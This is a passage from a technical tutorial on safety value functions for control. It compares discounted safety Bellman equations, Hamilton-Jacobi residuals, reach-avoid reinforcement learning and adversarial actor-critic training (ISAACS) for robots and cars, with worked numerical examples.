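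### The safety Bellman equation

A Bellman equation relates the value of a state to the values of the states that can follow it. The one for safety follows from the same observation as the HJ equation, that the smallest margin is either the present one or still to come. The action cannot change l(s), so the best action is the one that leads to the next state with the highest value:

V(s) = min{ l(s), max over a of V(s′) }

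This is the safety Bellman equation. It has no time argument because the horizon is infinite, and for now it has no disturbance.

RL algorithms solve such equations by repeatedly putting their current estimates into the right-hand side and taking the result as the new estimate of V(s). In ordinary RL the right-hand side is r + γ·max V(s′), and each round shrinks the largest error to at most γ times its previous size. This makes the update a contraction, which the standard convergence proofs for RL rely on.

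The safety Bellman equation has no discount factor. Suppose a car is parked 5 m from a wall, so its margin and true value are both 5, but the current estimate is −2. The car's next state is the same parked state, so the update gives min{5, −2} = −2, and the error remains however often the learner visits the state. Akametalu, Ghosh and colleagues point out in *A Minimum Discounted Reward Hamilton-Jacobi Formulation for Computing Reachable Sets* (2018) that any constant below the smallest margin anywhere also satisfies the equation. Over an infinite horizon, no terminal condition rules out such solutions.

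Grid solvers avoid this problem by starting from V = l. After k rounds, the grid holds the smallest margin over the next k steps, apart from interpolation error. A neural network can't reproduce these updates exactly, because each training step also changes its estimates at other states.

### Two ways to discount a minimum

Multiplying the margin t steps ahead by γ^t, as ordinary RL does with rewards, has the wrong effect on positive margins. It shrinks them toward zero, so a comfortable 5 m margin in the distant future looks like a near miss. Discounting should make distant margins matter less, which in a minimum means making them larger.

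Akametalu and colleagues therefore subtract an upper bound L on the margin before discounting, which makes every term negative or zero, and add L back afterward:

Z(s) = max over controls of [ L + min over t of γ^t·(l(s_t) − L) ]

In one-step form, this becomes

Z(s) = min{ l(s), (1 − γ)·L + γ·max over a of Z(s′) }

The discounted update moves the value slightly toward L, the best possible margin, at each step backward in time. The update is a contraction, and Akametalu and colleagues prove this with a disturbance included. They tested it on a point mass that has to stay inside a box of positions and speeds. Starting from zero at every grid point, the discounted update came within 0.0003 of the solution they had found from the usual start. The undiscounted update failed from the same start because the minimum of l and a number no greater than zero is never positive, so no state could become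 safe.

Because the computation can start from any initial guess, it can also save time by reusing the old solution when the model changes. In a pursuit game where the evader became more agile, this cut the computation from 417 seconds to 309. All these tests used grids and known dynamics. Akametalu and colleagues outlined how to train a function on transitions instead, but left that for later work.

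Fisac, Lugovoy and colleagues (2019), in *Bridging Hamilton-Jacobi Safety Analysis and Reinforcement Learning*, took that step with a different discounted equation:

V(s) = (1 − γ)·l(s) + γ·min{ l(s), max over a of V(s′) }

This version needs no bound L. One can think of γ as the probability that the episode continues. With probability 1 − γ, it ends now and the current margin is the score. The equation is still a standard starting point. *λ-Reachability* (2026) builds on it for humanoid robots, and *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning for Emergency Collision Avoidance* (2026) uses the same kind of discounted operator for cars.

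The contraction proof is short. Take any two guesses V₁ and V₂, and let D be the largest difference between them at any state. Whatever the state, the best next value under V₁ is within D of the best next value under V₂, since the action that is best for one guess scores at most D less under the other. Taking the minimum of each with the same l(s) cannot widen the gap:

| min{l, p} − min{l, q} | ≤ | p − q |

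The term (1 − γ)·l(s) is the same for both guesses, so it cancels when we subtract. The remaining term is multiplied by γ, so after one update the guesses differ by at most γ·D. If V₁ is a solution, the update leaves it unchanged, and each update reduces the error of V₂ to at most γ times its previous size. There cannot be two different solutions, because an update would leave both unchanged and yet shrink the gap between them. With γ = 1, the argument shows only that errors do not grow.

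For the parked car with γ = 0.9, the first update gives 0.1·5 + 0.9·(−2) = −1.3. The next three give −0.67, −0.10 and +0.41, and the estimate keeps rising toward 5.

### Discounting moves the boundary

The discounted equation has one solution, but it is not the true safety value. Suppose the best available trajectory has margins 3, 1 and −1 and then stays at −1. The true value at the start is −1, so the start is unsafe. We can compute the Fisac value backward from the end:

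- At the third state, where the margin stays at −1, the value is −1.
- At the second, it is (1 − γ)·1 + γ·(−1) = 1 − 2γ.
- At the start, it is (1 − γ)·3 + γ·(1 − 2γ) = 3 − 2γ − 2γ².

At γ = 0.9 this gives −0.42, which is too high but has the right sign. At γ = 0.8 it gives +0.12, so an unsafe state counts as safe. The sign changes at about γ = 0.82.

Akametalu's version has the same bias, and its size depends on L as well:

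| γ | Fisac | Akametalu, L = 3 | Akametalu, L = 10 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.8 | +0.12 | +0.44 | +2.80 |
| 0.9 | −0.42 | −0.24 | +1.09 |
| 0.99 | −0.94 | −0.92 | −0.78 |
| 1 (true value) | −1 | −1 | −1 |

The exact solution of either equation can misclassify an unsafe state as safe, but never the reverse. This is because Fisac's formula mixes in the present margin, which is never lower than the true value, and Akametalu's moves negative terms toward zero.

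Akametalu and colleagues correct for this bias by raising the threshold. If the worst moment of every optimal trajectory comes within N steps, then every unsafe state has Z ≤ L·(1 − γ^N). With L = 3, N = 2 and γ = 0.8, the threshold is 1.08, so the example's starting state, with a value of 0.44, is correctly classified as unsafe. But the new threshold also rejects safe states with small values. In the point-mass test, the threshold was 18% of L with the weaker of two discounts and 33% with the stronger. The designer also needs to know N, but may have little more than a guess for an unsolved system.

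A discount factor that looks mild can discount heavily when the time steps are short. The earlier car, 8 m from the wall at 10 m/s, has a true value of −2 and will hit the wall in just over a second. With steps of 0.1 seconds, its Fisac value at γ = 0.9 is +2.8. At γ = 0.99 the value is −1.3, which has the right sign.

El-Hajj and colleagues object that some discounted formulations achieve contraction by changing what the value means. For the related problem of reaching a target, they propose a discounted operator that keeps the zero boundary unchanged, and their numerical results closely match HJ solutions.

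### The opposite bias when there is a goal

Hsu, Rubies-Royo and colleagues (2021), in *Safety and Liveness Guarantees through Reach-Avoid Reinforcement Learning*, extended the method to tasks in which the system must reach a goal and avoid failure until it gets there. The undiscounted equation is the discrete-time counterpart of the reach-avoid HJ equation, with r(s) again positive inside the goal:

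V(s) = min{ l(s), max{ r(s), max over a of V(s′) } }

The discounted version is

V(s) = (1 − γ)·min{ l(s), r(s) } + γ·min{ l(s), max{ r(s), max over a of V(s′) } }

The contraction proof is almost unchanged, but the bias from discounting reverses. For example, a trajectory might have a safety margin that is always 2 and a goal function with values −3, −1 and 1 that then stays at 1. The system reaches the goal safely, so the true value is 1. The discounted value at the start is −3 + 2γ + 2γ², which is the earlier formula with its signs flipped. This is +0.42 at γ = 0.9 but −0.12 at γ = 0.8, so heavier discounting rejects a starting state from which the system would have succeeded.

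If an episode ends early, a system that has not yet failed gets a positive score in the safety problem, whereas a system that has not yet reached its target gets a negative score in the reach-avoid problem. Hsu and colleagues prove that every γ below 1 gives a reach-avoid set that lies inside the true one, and that the sets grow toward the true set as γ approaches 1, under mild conditions. This result holds for the exact solution of the discounted equation, not for a network's approximation of it.

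*Stochastic Minimum-Cost Reach-Avoid Reinforcement Learning* (2026) develops another contraction-based equation for systems whose motion is partly random. The equation's value is a lower bound on the probability of reaching the goal safely.

### Raising gamma during training

γ must be very close to 1 for accuracy, but learning converges faster when it is lower. The contraction bound guarantees a hundredfold reduction in error after 44 rounds at γ = 0.9, 459 at 0.99, and about 46,000 at 0.9999.

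The usual compromise is to start with a low γ and raise it during training. In Hsu and colleagues' schedule, γ starts at 0.8 and its distance from 1 halves after every twentieth of the training run, giving 0.9, 0.95, 0.975, and so on up to 0.999999. At 0.8, the value depends mostly on the next five or so steps, so a network can learn it quickly. Each increase extends this horizon, and the network starts the new problem from a nearly correct answer. DeepReach's curriculum, which extends the time window backward from the final time, uses much the same idea.

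Hsu and colleagues found that starting the discount factor γ at 0.99 made convergence extremely slow and produced a poor value function. However, they successfully trained a simple two-dimensional system with γ fixed at 0.9999.

Annealing also affects how the network can be used partway through training. In the reach-avoid problem, the exact solution at each stage is conservative, so the learner could in principle use it to limit exploration. In the pure safety problem, the early safe sets are too large and shrink toward the true one, so a safety filter built on an early set would intervene too late.

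### Q-learning and actor-critic training

Q-learning stores a value Q(s, a) for each combination of state and action: the score from taking a now and acting optimally afterward. This makes it possible to choose an action without a model, by comparing the Q values at the current state. Fisac's equation gives the training target for a transition from s to s′:

target = (1 − γ)·l(s) + γ·min{ l(s), max over a′ of Q(s′, a′) }

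Suppose l(s) = 3, γ = 0.9, and the two actions available at s′ have Q values of −0.5 and 1.4. The target is 0.1·3 + 0.9·1.4 = 1.56. If Q(s, a) is currently 2, a learning rate of 0.1 moves it to 1.956. Ordinary RL code needs little change beyond the formula for the target.

With a finite table, Q-learning converges to the exact discounted solution if it keeps trying every action in every state and reduces its learning rate suitably. Replacing the table with a neural network removes that guarantee, because an update at one state changes the values at others. Hsu and colleagues used double deep Q-learning, which uses two networks to limit this problem. The online network trains at every step and picks the action a′. The target network, a slowly updated copy, estimates that action's value. The program also stores past transitions in a replay buffer and trains on random samples from it.

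The maximum over a′ is easy to find with three or four actions but not with continuous steering and braking. Actor-critic methods avoid this search by using the actor's chosen action in the critic's target instead of the maximizing one. The critic therefore learns how safe the system is under the current actor. If the actor chooses poor actions, the learned safe set will be smaller than the true one, ignoring the effects of discounting and network error.

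Fisac and colleagues checked Q-learning against analytic and numerical solutions. They then used value learning, as well as policy gradients, which adjust a controller's weights directly to improve its score, to learn safe sets and controllers for simulated systems with up to 18 state variables. Eighteen is three times the practical limit for grids, so the largest cases have no grid solution to measure the error against.

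Hsu and colleagues checked each network's predictions for errors by comparing them with what happened when its own policy ran in simulation. A false success is a state from which the network predicts success but its policy fails.

| Problem | State variables | False-success rate | False-failure rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Car with a high turning rate | 3 | 6.6% | 5.1% |
| Car with a low turning rate | 3 | 7.9% | 2.5% |
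| Lunar lander | 6 | 20% | 4% |
| Attacker against defender | 6 | 23.3% | 6.7% |

The exact solution is conservatively biased, so it should rule out false successes, yet false successes outnumber false failures in every row. The network's approximation errors evidently outweigh this bias. Some of the states behind these false successes may be in the reach-avoid set and fail only because of the learned policy, but a user who relies on the prediction would still crash.

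Hsu and colleagues therefore treat the network as an "untrusted oracle". Before accepting a state, they simulate the learned policy from that state and check the outcome. For the two cars, this check reduced false successes to zero by construction and left false-failure rates of 4.8% and 2.5%. It requires an accurate simulator at run time.

They also compared their reach-avoid objective with an ordinary discounted sum on a point that moves steadily upward and can only steer sideways. The sum rewarded reaching the target and penalized hitting an obstacle. With a well-chosen penalty, policies trained on the sum did reasonably well, although their paths often passed close to obstacles. With a penalty ten times smaller, they learned much more slowly. In a second layout with two thin obstacles, they failed to steer around the obstacles from the region below, even when each training episode ended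 at a collision. The reach-avoid policy was right almost everywhere except in some areas near the upper boundary of the set.

### Training against an adversary

With a disturbance, the equation becomes a game. The discounted version, named after the game theorist Rufus Isaacs, is

V(s) = (1 − γ)·l(s) + γ·min{ l(s), max over u, min over d, of V(s′) }

The update is still a contraction if the program computes the inner maximum and minimum exactly, which it can do when each side has only a few actions. In the attacker-defender game, each car can turn left, turn right or go straight, so the network outputs nine values for each state, and the program compares them to find each side's best choice.

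Even so, the learned defender was far from the worst case the attacker could face. Hsu and colleagues sampled states from which the attacker had beaten it, and searched through 59,049 action sequences for a better defence. They found one for 33% of these states. In one example, the learned defender chased the attacker when it should have blocked the way to the target.

Continuous disturbances rule out such a table. Hsu, Nguyen and Fisac (2022), in *ISAACS*, train a third network that chooses the disturbance. The name stands for Iterative Soft Adversarial Actor-Critic for Safety. "Soft" refers to soft actor-critic, a standard algorithm whose policies are partly random and receive a bonus for staying so, which encourages exploration. The critic Q(s, u, d) takes both players' actions as input. Before the main loop, the program trains a controller with no disturbance, and then an adversary to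 attack that fixed controller. The loop then runs as follows:

1. The program draws a starting state and picks an adversary from a leaderboard of past versions, favouring those that win more often.
2. The controller and this adversary play an episode of up to 200 steps, and the program stores every transition.
3. The critic trains on stored transitions, with targets from the discounted Isaacs equation. The current controller and adversary supply the next actions.
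4. The adversary trains to lower Q at every gradient step. The controller trains to raise Q, but only at every τ-th step.
5. From time to time, the current controller and adversary join the leaderboards. All saved controllers play all saved adversaries, and the worst performer on each side drops out if its list is full.

Updating the controller slowly preserves the disturbance's advantage in the game, because the disturbance has time to find a good response before the controller changes again. The leaderboard keeps the controller from specializing against a single opponent.

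Hsu, Nguyen and Fisac tested the method on a small simulated race car on a road 1.2 m wide with five obstacles. The car has five state variables, few enough for a grid solution to serve as a reference. That grid holds 91 million values in 0.7 GB, while the ISAACS networks have about 70,000 weights. The critic had a false-safe rate of 1.4% and a false-unsafe rate of 20.4%. A likely cause of the high false-unsafe rate is that the critic evaluates an imperfect and partly random controller. Discounting cannot explain it, since discounting only raises values.

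The learned controller failed from 10.4% of the truly safe states when tested against the worst disturbance from the grid solution. It was still much more robust than a controller trained without disturbances or with random ones. Random disturbances are rarely the worst case, so they prepare a controller for typical conditions. Training against stronger adversaries improved robustness further, and the controller trained against the strongest was nearly as robust as the grid solution.

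Simulating the controller against the learned adversary was a less reliable test of safety. Of the states from which the controller would fail in the true worst case, 12% looked safe in these simulations.

The last experiment used the networks as safety filters for a task controller that would otherwise have crashed. A filter that relied on the sign of the critic's value kept the car safe in 94% of runs. Simulating the learned controller against the learned adversary before each action raised this to 99%. A filter that checked the learned controller against every allowed disturbance over the next 50 steps reached 100%, but intervened more often. Requiring the critic's value to be at least 0.05 instead of zero also prevented every crash in this test, but it gives no guarantee and the threshold must be tuned by hand.

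### The moving target

In supervised training, the target for a given input stays fixed, but in ISAACS the critic's target depends on its own estimate at the next state and on the next actions of the controller and the adversary. All three change during training, so an estimate that was correct earlier may become wrong even if the estimate itself hasn't changed.

For example, a car may be so close to a post that it can avoid hitting it only by swerving with the crosswind, which the adversary controls. If the adversary has learned to push left, the controller learns to swerve left, and the critic's value rises above zero. Then the adversary learns to push right, the car hits the post, and the value falls. The controller switches to the right, the value recovers, and the cycle can start again. The true value is negative throughout, because it assumes an adversary that always responds to the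 swerve. Whenever the adversary lags behind the controller, the critic learns values that are too high, which are potential false positives.

ISAACS reduces the problem by taking the targets from a slowly changing copy of the critic, updating the controller less often than the other networks, and bringing back old adversaries from the leaderboard. These measures do not restore the contraction proof, which assumes that both sides play their exact best response at every state. *MAGICS* (2024) represents the coupling between critic, controller and adversary explicitly in the training objectives, and proves that its version converges if it starts close enough to an equilibrium. Networks can also lose what they have learned when they train on new data. Ganai and colleagues cite this "catastrophic forgetting" as one reason why safety is hard to guarantee within a limited number of training steps.

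Methods that train on the HJ equation usually have no adversary network. They read the worst disturbance off the gradient of V. For the ISAACS race car this would be especially simple, because each of the five disturbances adds directly to the rate of change of one state variable. In continuous time, the worst choice for component i is

d_i = −d_max · sign(∂V/∂x_i)

Five signs replace the adversary network and change as soon as V does, so the adversary never lags behind the critic. But the signs give the worst disturbance only for the current V. If the critic's gradient is wrong, the disturbance pushes the wrong way, and the resulting error feeds back into training. Teoh and colleagues added a search over disturbances to MADR partly for this reason. A learned adversary gathers experience from whole episodes, so it can also exploit weaknesses that the critic's gradient does not reveal. It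 needs only a simulator that accepts a disturbance as input, whereas using the sign formula requires knowing how the disturbance enters the dynamics.

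## Are the two training objectives solving the same problem?

DeepReach and its successors train a network until it satisfies the HJ equation at sampled states. The reinforcement learning methods train a network until its value at each state is consistent with its value at the next state. These two conditions become the same as the time step shrinks, but only without a discount factor. Each condition also has many wrong solutions, which the two families of methods exclude in different ways.

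### From one residual to the other

Take a candidate value V that is smooth around a state x, and let the system move for a short time dt under the best control and the worst disturbance. To first order, the value at the next state x′ is

V(x′, t + dt) ≈ V(x, t) + dt·(V_t + H)

The Bellman residual is the amount by which V misses the undiscounted safety Bellman equation, min{ l, V(x′, t + dt) } − V. Moving the −V inside the minimum and inserting the expansion turns it into

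min{ l − V, dt·(V_t + H) }

The HJ residual is min{ l − V, V_t + H }, where V_t + H describes how V changes along the motion. The expanded reinforcement learning residual differs only in multiplying V_t + H by dt. Since dt is positive, this does not change whether the minimum is zero. The expansion omits terms of order dt², which vanish faster than dt(V_t + H) as dt goes to zero. In the limit, both residuals are zero for the same functions.

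The agreement is already close at a practical step length. If the braking car is 12 m from the wall at 10 m/s and can brake at 5 m/s², its true value is 12 − 100/10 = 2. After one 0.1-second step of full braking, it has covered 0.975 m and slowed to 9.5 m/s, so its value is 11.025 − 9.025, which is still 2, and both residuals are zero.

The optimistic guess V = d − v²/16 equals 5.75 at the start. Under full braking it changes at −10 + 6.25 = −3.75 m per second, which is its HJ residual. After one step of 0.1 seconds it equals 5.384, so its Bellman residual is −0.366, close to the −0.375 expected from the expansion. With steps of 0.01 seconds, the Bellman residual is −0.0374, or −3.74 per second.

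This works only if the simulator is accurate. If a crude simulator ignored the braking during the first step and moved the car a full metre, the true value afterward would be 1.975, and the correct answer would have a residual of −0.025. This error also shrinks with the square of the time step.

The expansion fails at creases, where V has no gradient, so convergence proofs work with viscosity solutions instead.

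### What the discount adds

At γ = 0.99, Fisac's discounted equation gives the car a target of 0.01·12 + 0.99·2 = 2.10. The true value of 2 therefore has a residual of 0.10, so training pushes the network away from it. The exact solution of the discounted equation at this state is 2.69.

Wherever the worst moment still lies ahead, the true value has a residual of (1 − γ)·(l − V), which does not depend on the length of the time step. If a designer shortens the steps to 0.01 seconds and leaves γ at 0.99, the true value still has a residual of 0.10. Without discounting, the badly wrong guess d − v²/16 would have a residual of only 0.037 in size. To keep the problem the same when the step changes, the designer has to tie the discount to time, with γ = e^(−λ·dt) for a fixed rate λ. A γ of 0.99 per 0.1 seconds corresponds to a λ of about 0.1 per second. Dividing the discounted residual by dt and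 letting dt shrink then gives

min{ l − V, V_t + H + λ·(l − V) } = 0

The discounted Bellman equation thus has its own HJ counterpart, with an extra term that raises the solution wherever the present margin exceeds the value. As γ approaches 1, λ goes to zero and the extra term disappears.

A self-supervised method could train on this modified equation and would then agree with discounted RL. *Solving Reach- and Stabilize-Avoid Problems Using Discounted Reachability* (2025) proves two results that establish such an agreement for its own discounted value function. That function is the only bounded, Lipschitz-continuous viscosity solution of the HJ equation, and repeated Bellman updates converge to it from any starting guess. The results provide two independent ways to compute the same function, but that function is still the discounted value. DeepReach and discounted RL disagree because they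 solve different problems, so changing the solver would not remove the disagreement.

### Functions that fit both equations and are wrong

Even without a discount, a zero residual does not guarantee that V is the safety value. The simplest counterexample is the low constant mentioned earlier, V = c, for which the HJ residual is min{ l − c, 0 } = 0 and the Bellman update returns min{ l, c } = c. A network that outputs −100 everywhere can therefore satisfy both equations while labelling every state unsafe.

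The infinite-horizon equation has a family of solutions between this constant and the true value. If V solves it, so does min{ V, c } for any constant c, because capping V before taking the maximums and minimums gives the same result as capping it afterwards. Capping the car's value at 3 m doesn't change the safe set, but capping it at −1 m leaves no safe states.

None of these wrong solutions exceeds the true V. Suppose W solves the undiscounted Bellman equation exactly over an infinite horizon. Then W is at most l everywhere, and every state has a control that keeps W from falling at the next step, whatever the disturbance. A controller that always chooses such controls keeps the margin at or above the starting value of W. Since V is the best margin any controller can guarantee, V is at least W.

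This protection depends on an exact solution, which a network never reaches. If the network's value drops by 2 mm at every 0.02-second step, the residual looks negligible. But over ten seconds the drops add up to 1 m, so a state with a predicted margin of 0.9 m may be unsafe.

### Terminal condition or discount factor

Self-supervised methods exclude the wrong solutions with the terminal condition V(x, T) = l(x), which no constant can satisfy unless the margin is the same everywhere. The network then needs time as an extra input, its solution covers only the horizon T, and errors at late times carry over to earlier ones. The condition can also fail to exclude wrong solutions when training samples the residual at random. A network could match l at the final time but drop to −100 just before it, and the residual would be huge only in a short interval that few samples hit. DeepReach's backward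 curriculum avoids this by concentrating early training on that interval.

RL methods use the discount instead. *Reachability-Based Safety Guarantees using Efficient Initializations* (2019) describes the effect as forgetting an incorrect initialization over a long enough horizon. The drawback for the avoid problem is that the discount replaces overly cautious solutions with an overly optimistic one.

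Another option is to keep γ at 1 and supply known values for some states. *On the Uniqueness of Solution for the Bellman Equation of LTL Objectives* (2024) proves a result of this kind for temporal logic, in which goals are formulas such as "visit A repeatedly and never enter B". The Bellman equation there has the right value as its only solution exactly when either γ is below 1, or γ equals 1 and the solution is zero in every group of states that the system cannot leave and where the goal fails.

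Castellano, Min and colleagues (2024), in *Learning safety critics via a non-contractive binary Bellman operator*, apply the idea to safety by replacing the margin with a yes-or-no label. Let i(s) be 1 in the failure set and 0 elsewhere. The label b is 1 if an action leads to unavoidable failure and 0 if the system can still stay safe forever, and it satisfies

b(s, a) = i(s) + (1 − i(s))·min over a′ of b(s′, a′)

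One exact solution to the equation labels every state unsafe. Castellano and colleagues prove that, for deterministic systems with finitely many actions, every other exact solution identifies a set where the system can remain safely forever. The system cannot enter this set from outside, because the equation would then have labelled the outside state safe too. The set can still be smaller than the true safe set. For example, if a robot may start in either of two closed rooms that both have safe places to stand, an exact solution can label one room safe and all of the other unsafe.

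Castellano and colleagues steer the network away from the all-unsafe solution by training it on some state-action pairs known to be safe. They tested this on a pendulum that must not fall past the horizontal, using pairs near the upright position as the known-safe examples. A policy that chose at random among the actions the network labelled safe kept the pendulum up in almost every episode. A critic trained on Fisac's equation with γ = 0.9999 achieved full safety only with conservative thresholds, which left the policy fewer actions to choose from. The pendulum has only two state variables, so it is unclear how many known-safe examples a harder system would need. Their program also checks the equation only on stored transitions, while the theorem requires it to hold everywhere.

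### A tiny residual on the wrong solution

*Is Bellman Equation Enough for Learning Control?* (You, Molu and Abraham, 2025) studies how easily a network ends up at a wrong solution for accumulated costs, where the algebra is simple enough to list the solutions. In a one-dimensional version, a state x drifts away from zero according to dx/dt = x + u, and the cost x² + u² accumulates over time. Substituting V = p·x² into the HJ equation gives p² − 2p − 1 = 0, so p is 1 + √2 or 1 − √2. The positive solution gives a controller that brings x back to zero, and the negative one gives a controller under which x grows exponentially. A person would discard the negative solution because a sum of squares can't be negative, but its residual in the HJ equation is exactly zero.

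For linear systems with n state variables, You and colleagues prove that, under standard conditions, there are at least as many solutions as ways to choose n items from 2n. This minimum is 6 for two variables, 924 for six and about 2.7 million for twelve. Only one solution gives a stable system. They trained a network on the two-variable version of the example above, using 10,000 sampled states. The mean squared residual fell below 0.0001, but the network had learned the unstable solution plus a constant, and its controller drove the state away from zero.

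These counts apply to accumulated costs and do not carry over to the safety equation, but two of the findings bear on it.

A discount does not always make the solution unique. You et al. show that a discounted linear problem has the same equation as an undiscounted one with more stable dynamics, so it too has many solutions. This doesn't contradict the contraction proof, because the proof compares bounded functions and p·x² grows without limit. El-Hajj et al. assume a bounded margin for this reason. A signed distance is unbounded unless the designer caps it or limits the state space. A network trained on a limited region has a related problem, because trajectories that leave the region reach states where nothing constrains the network's values.

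Boundary conditions can be too weak or contradictory. In the two-variable example, fixing V at 2.41 on the unit circle still admits the unstable solution, shifted up by 2.83. Adding a second circle with V = 0 leaves no solution. The terminal condition for safety is much stronger, because it specifies the value of every state at the final time.

The remedy from You and colleagues is a network that can only represent functions that are zero at the goal and positive elsewhere. On a cart-pole and a drone, it found stabilizing controllers where an ordinary network reached a low residual but diverged. Singh and colleagues also restrict what the network can represent, by building in the terminal condition. The restriction to positive functions suits only tasks with a single resting point.

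### Safety as an accumulated cost

Can a discount give a unique solution without moving the boundary? Solanki, El-Hajj and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability and Reinforcement Learning*, do this by giving up the minimum and going back to a sum. They use a running cost h that is zero outside the failure set and negative inside it, for instance minus the depth of penetration. They develop the theory for reaching a target, where the control minimizes the total, and note that the avoid version only requires a control that maximizes it:

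V(x, t) = max over u of the integral, from t to T, of e^(−λ(s − t))·h(x(s)) ds

In the avoid version, their theorem states that V is negative where failure is unavoidable and zero everywhere else. A trajectory that never fails accumulates only zeros. One that enters the failure set, which they assume is open, stays inside for at least a moment and accumulates a negative amount. Nothing later can cancel this amount because h is never positive, and the positive discount weights can shrink the total but not change its sign.

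This is a precise version of the earlier observation that a penalty for failure is enough to separate safe flights from unsafe ones. Because the objective is an ordinary discounted sum, standard RL code can optimize it without modification.

Solanki and colleagues then connect the sum to an HJ equation in three steps:

1. They define a Bellman update that uses the exact motion and exact cost over a step of length σ. The value function satisfies it for every σ, and the update is a contraction with factor e^(−λσ).
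2. Real programs approximate both the motion and the cost, which changes the solution slightly. A classical theorem by Barles and Souganidis guarantees that these approximate solutions converge to the viscosity solution as σ shrinks if the update has three properties. It must be monotone, so that raising its input never lowers its output. It must be stable, so that bounded inputs give bounded outputs. And it must be consistent, so that it reproduces the HJ equation to first order in σ. Solanki and colleagues prove all three.
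3. They show that for smooth functions the Bellman residual divided by σ converges to the HJ residual. With no minimum over time there is no l − V branch, so the match covers the whole residual.

The convergence result covers only exact solutions of the approximate update. For a network that nearly solves it, the contraction gives a weaker bound. If the Bellman residual is at most ε everywhere, the value is off by at most ε/(1 − γ), which is about 20ε at the paper's settings.

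Their main experiment uses a double integrator, a point whose acceleration is the control. The target is a disk in the plane of position and speed. On a grid, the region where the new value function is negative matched the reachable tube from the classical equation. They then trained a small sine network on Bellman targets alone, with λ = 1 and steps of 0.05 seconds. Its mean error against a grid solution of the discounted HJ equation was 0.0215, and its largest error was 0.1006. In four- and six-dimensional versions, the HJ residual fell during training even though the program minimized only the Bellman loss. Those tests had no reference solution, and a falling residual is weak evidence given what You and colleagues found.

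### When every safe state has value zero

The theorem relies on distinguishing zero from values slightly below it, which a network cannot do reliably. Solanki and colleagues acknowledge that the zero level set is "numerically degenerate", and drew the boundary in their plots from the classical solution. They report errors in the value, but not how many states the network put on the wrong side of that boundary.

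The listed settings for this benchmark include a target radius of 0.5 and a cost scale of 1, so h is never below −0.5, and with λ = 1 every value lies between −0.5 and 0. The largest error is a fifth of that range. A state that needs t seconds to reach the target has a value no further from zero than 0.5·e^(−t). This limit is smaller than the largest error when t is above 1.6, and smaller than the mean error when t is above 3.2. In the avoid version, these would be states where a crash is certain but still a few seconds away, which is when a warning is most useful.

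El-Hajj and colleagues, from the same group in Delft, keep the minimum and multiply each future margin by e^(−λs), which also preserves its sign. Over an infinite horizon this has the same weakness. A car parked 5 m from the wall always has a margin of 5 m, but its smallest discounted margin tends to zero. A finite horizon keeps the value positive, though with λ = 1 and a five-second horizon it is only 0.03 m.

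The table gives the value under each formulation when the car is moving at 10 m/s and is 10 cm to either side of the true boundary, with short time steps and an infinite horizon. In this calculation, the car can sink into the wall and stop inside it.

| Formulation | λ per second | 10.1 m away (safe) | 9.9 m away (unsafe) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Undiscounted minimum | 0 | +0.10 | −0.10 |
| Fisac's discounted minimum | 0.1 | +0.73 | +0.53 |
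| Fisac's discounted minimum | 1 | +4.42 | +4.22 |
| Sign-preserving minimum, El-Hajj and colleagues | 0.1 | 0 | −0.08 |
| Sign-preserving minimum, El-Hajj and colleagues | 1 | 0 | −0.014 |
| Running cost, Solanki and colleagues | 0.1 | 0 | −0.83 |
| Running cost, Solanki and colleagues | 1 | 0 | −0.015 |

Fisac's version misclassifies the unsafe car at both rates, but the two cars' values still differ by 0.2, as they should. A well-chosen threshold would separate them, although the right threshold varies from state to state. The sign-preserving versions classify both cars correctly, but at λ = 1 an error of 0.015 is enough to confuse one car with the other.

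Lowering λ to 0.1 helps by giving the running cost a much larger gap, partly because the cost is measured in metre-seconds and the car accumulates penalty for longer. But the contraction is then about ten times weaker per step, so learning is slower and the bound on the network's error is ten times looser. Solanki and colleagues observed this effect on learning speed when they varied λ from 1 to 3. The training loss fell faster at higher λ, though each λ also defines a different objective.

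A flat value function also affects control, because its gradient is zero throughout the interior of the safe set. ∇V · f is then zero for every control and can't be used to choose braking over another action. Comparing the values of next states helps only at the boundary, where a wrong action leads to a slightly negative value. For a moving car, the undiscounted V has a useful gradient well before the boundary.

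### Differences that remain when the solutions agree

Even if both methods aim at the same function, they approach it differently, and since no network reaches zero residual, they can end up with different errors.

The factor dt changes the balance between the two branches. Suppose V exceeds the margin l by 0.2 m at some state and falls at 1 m per second along the best motion. The HJ residual is −1 and comes from the dynamics branch. With steps of 0.1 seconds, the Bellman residual is −0.2 and comes from the margin branch. At this state, the HJ method therefore corrects how V changes along the motion, while the Bellman method lowers V toward l. Dividing the Bellman residual by dt would make its dynamics branch match the HJ one, but would also make its margin branch ten times larger.

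The methods also differ in which values they adjust. When the optimistic guess of 5.75 falls to 5.384 one step later, RL treats the later value as a fixed target during each update and lowers the earlier one. Later values therefore correct earlier ones, but the target changes as training proceeds, and the procedure does not follow the gradient of any single loss. Training on the HJ residual differentiates the whole expression and has a fixed loss. It can reduce that loss by lowering the earlier value or by raising the later one, even if the later one was right. The terminal condition and the backward curriculum limit the resulting error.

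DeepReach samples states uniformly from a chosen region, while RL usually learns from the states its policies visit. The average residual can be small on one set of states even when errors are large on the other. The choice of sampling method is more a convention than a requirement, since Park and Tu compute HJ residuals along simulated trajectories, and Solanki and colleagues train on Bellman targets at uniformly sampled states.

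A finite-horizon network must learn a separate value function for each amount of time remaining, while an infinite-horizon network learns only one function of the state. The finite-horizon network needs no discount, because its values follow from the terminal condition in a fixed number of backward steps.

The largest practical difference is that RL can learn from recorded transitions alone, without access to the dynamics. The experiments that support the unification do not use this advantage. Solanki and colleagues simulate every candidate control from every sampled state. El-Hajj and colleagues use exact simulations of a known model, and say that "approximate dynamic programming" is a more precise term for their method than RL. Neither group shows that a learner with only recorded experience would reach the same solution.

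Designers can also mix these choices. Feng and colleagues' 2026 gradient-free method minimizes an undiscounted Bellman error, as an RL method might, but starts from an exact terminal condition and works backward. It splits the horizon into windows with a separate network for each, then freezes each trained network and uses it as the boundary condition for the preceding window.

To find the best control, the program tries the minimum and maximum of each control component in a simulator, much as Chilakamarri and colleagues do, and compares the values of the two next states. To first order, the difference is dt times the coefficient whose sign determines the bang-bang control, so the program can find that sign without computing ∇V. It does the same for the disturbance, then trains policy networks to imitate the resulting actions. This replaces the contest between two learning players with supervised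 training. The method still needs a simulator that can start from any state, and dynamics in which the control and the disturbance enter linearly.

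## How can a controller be trained directly on reachable sets?

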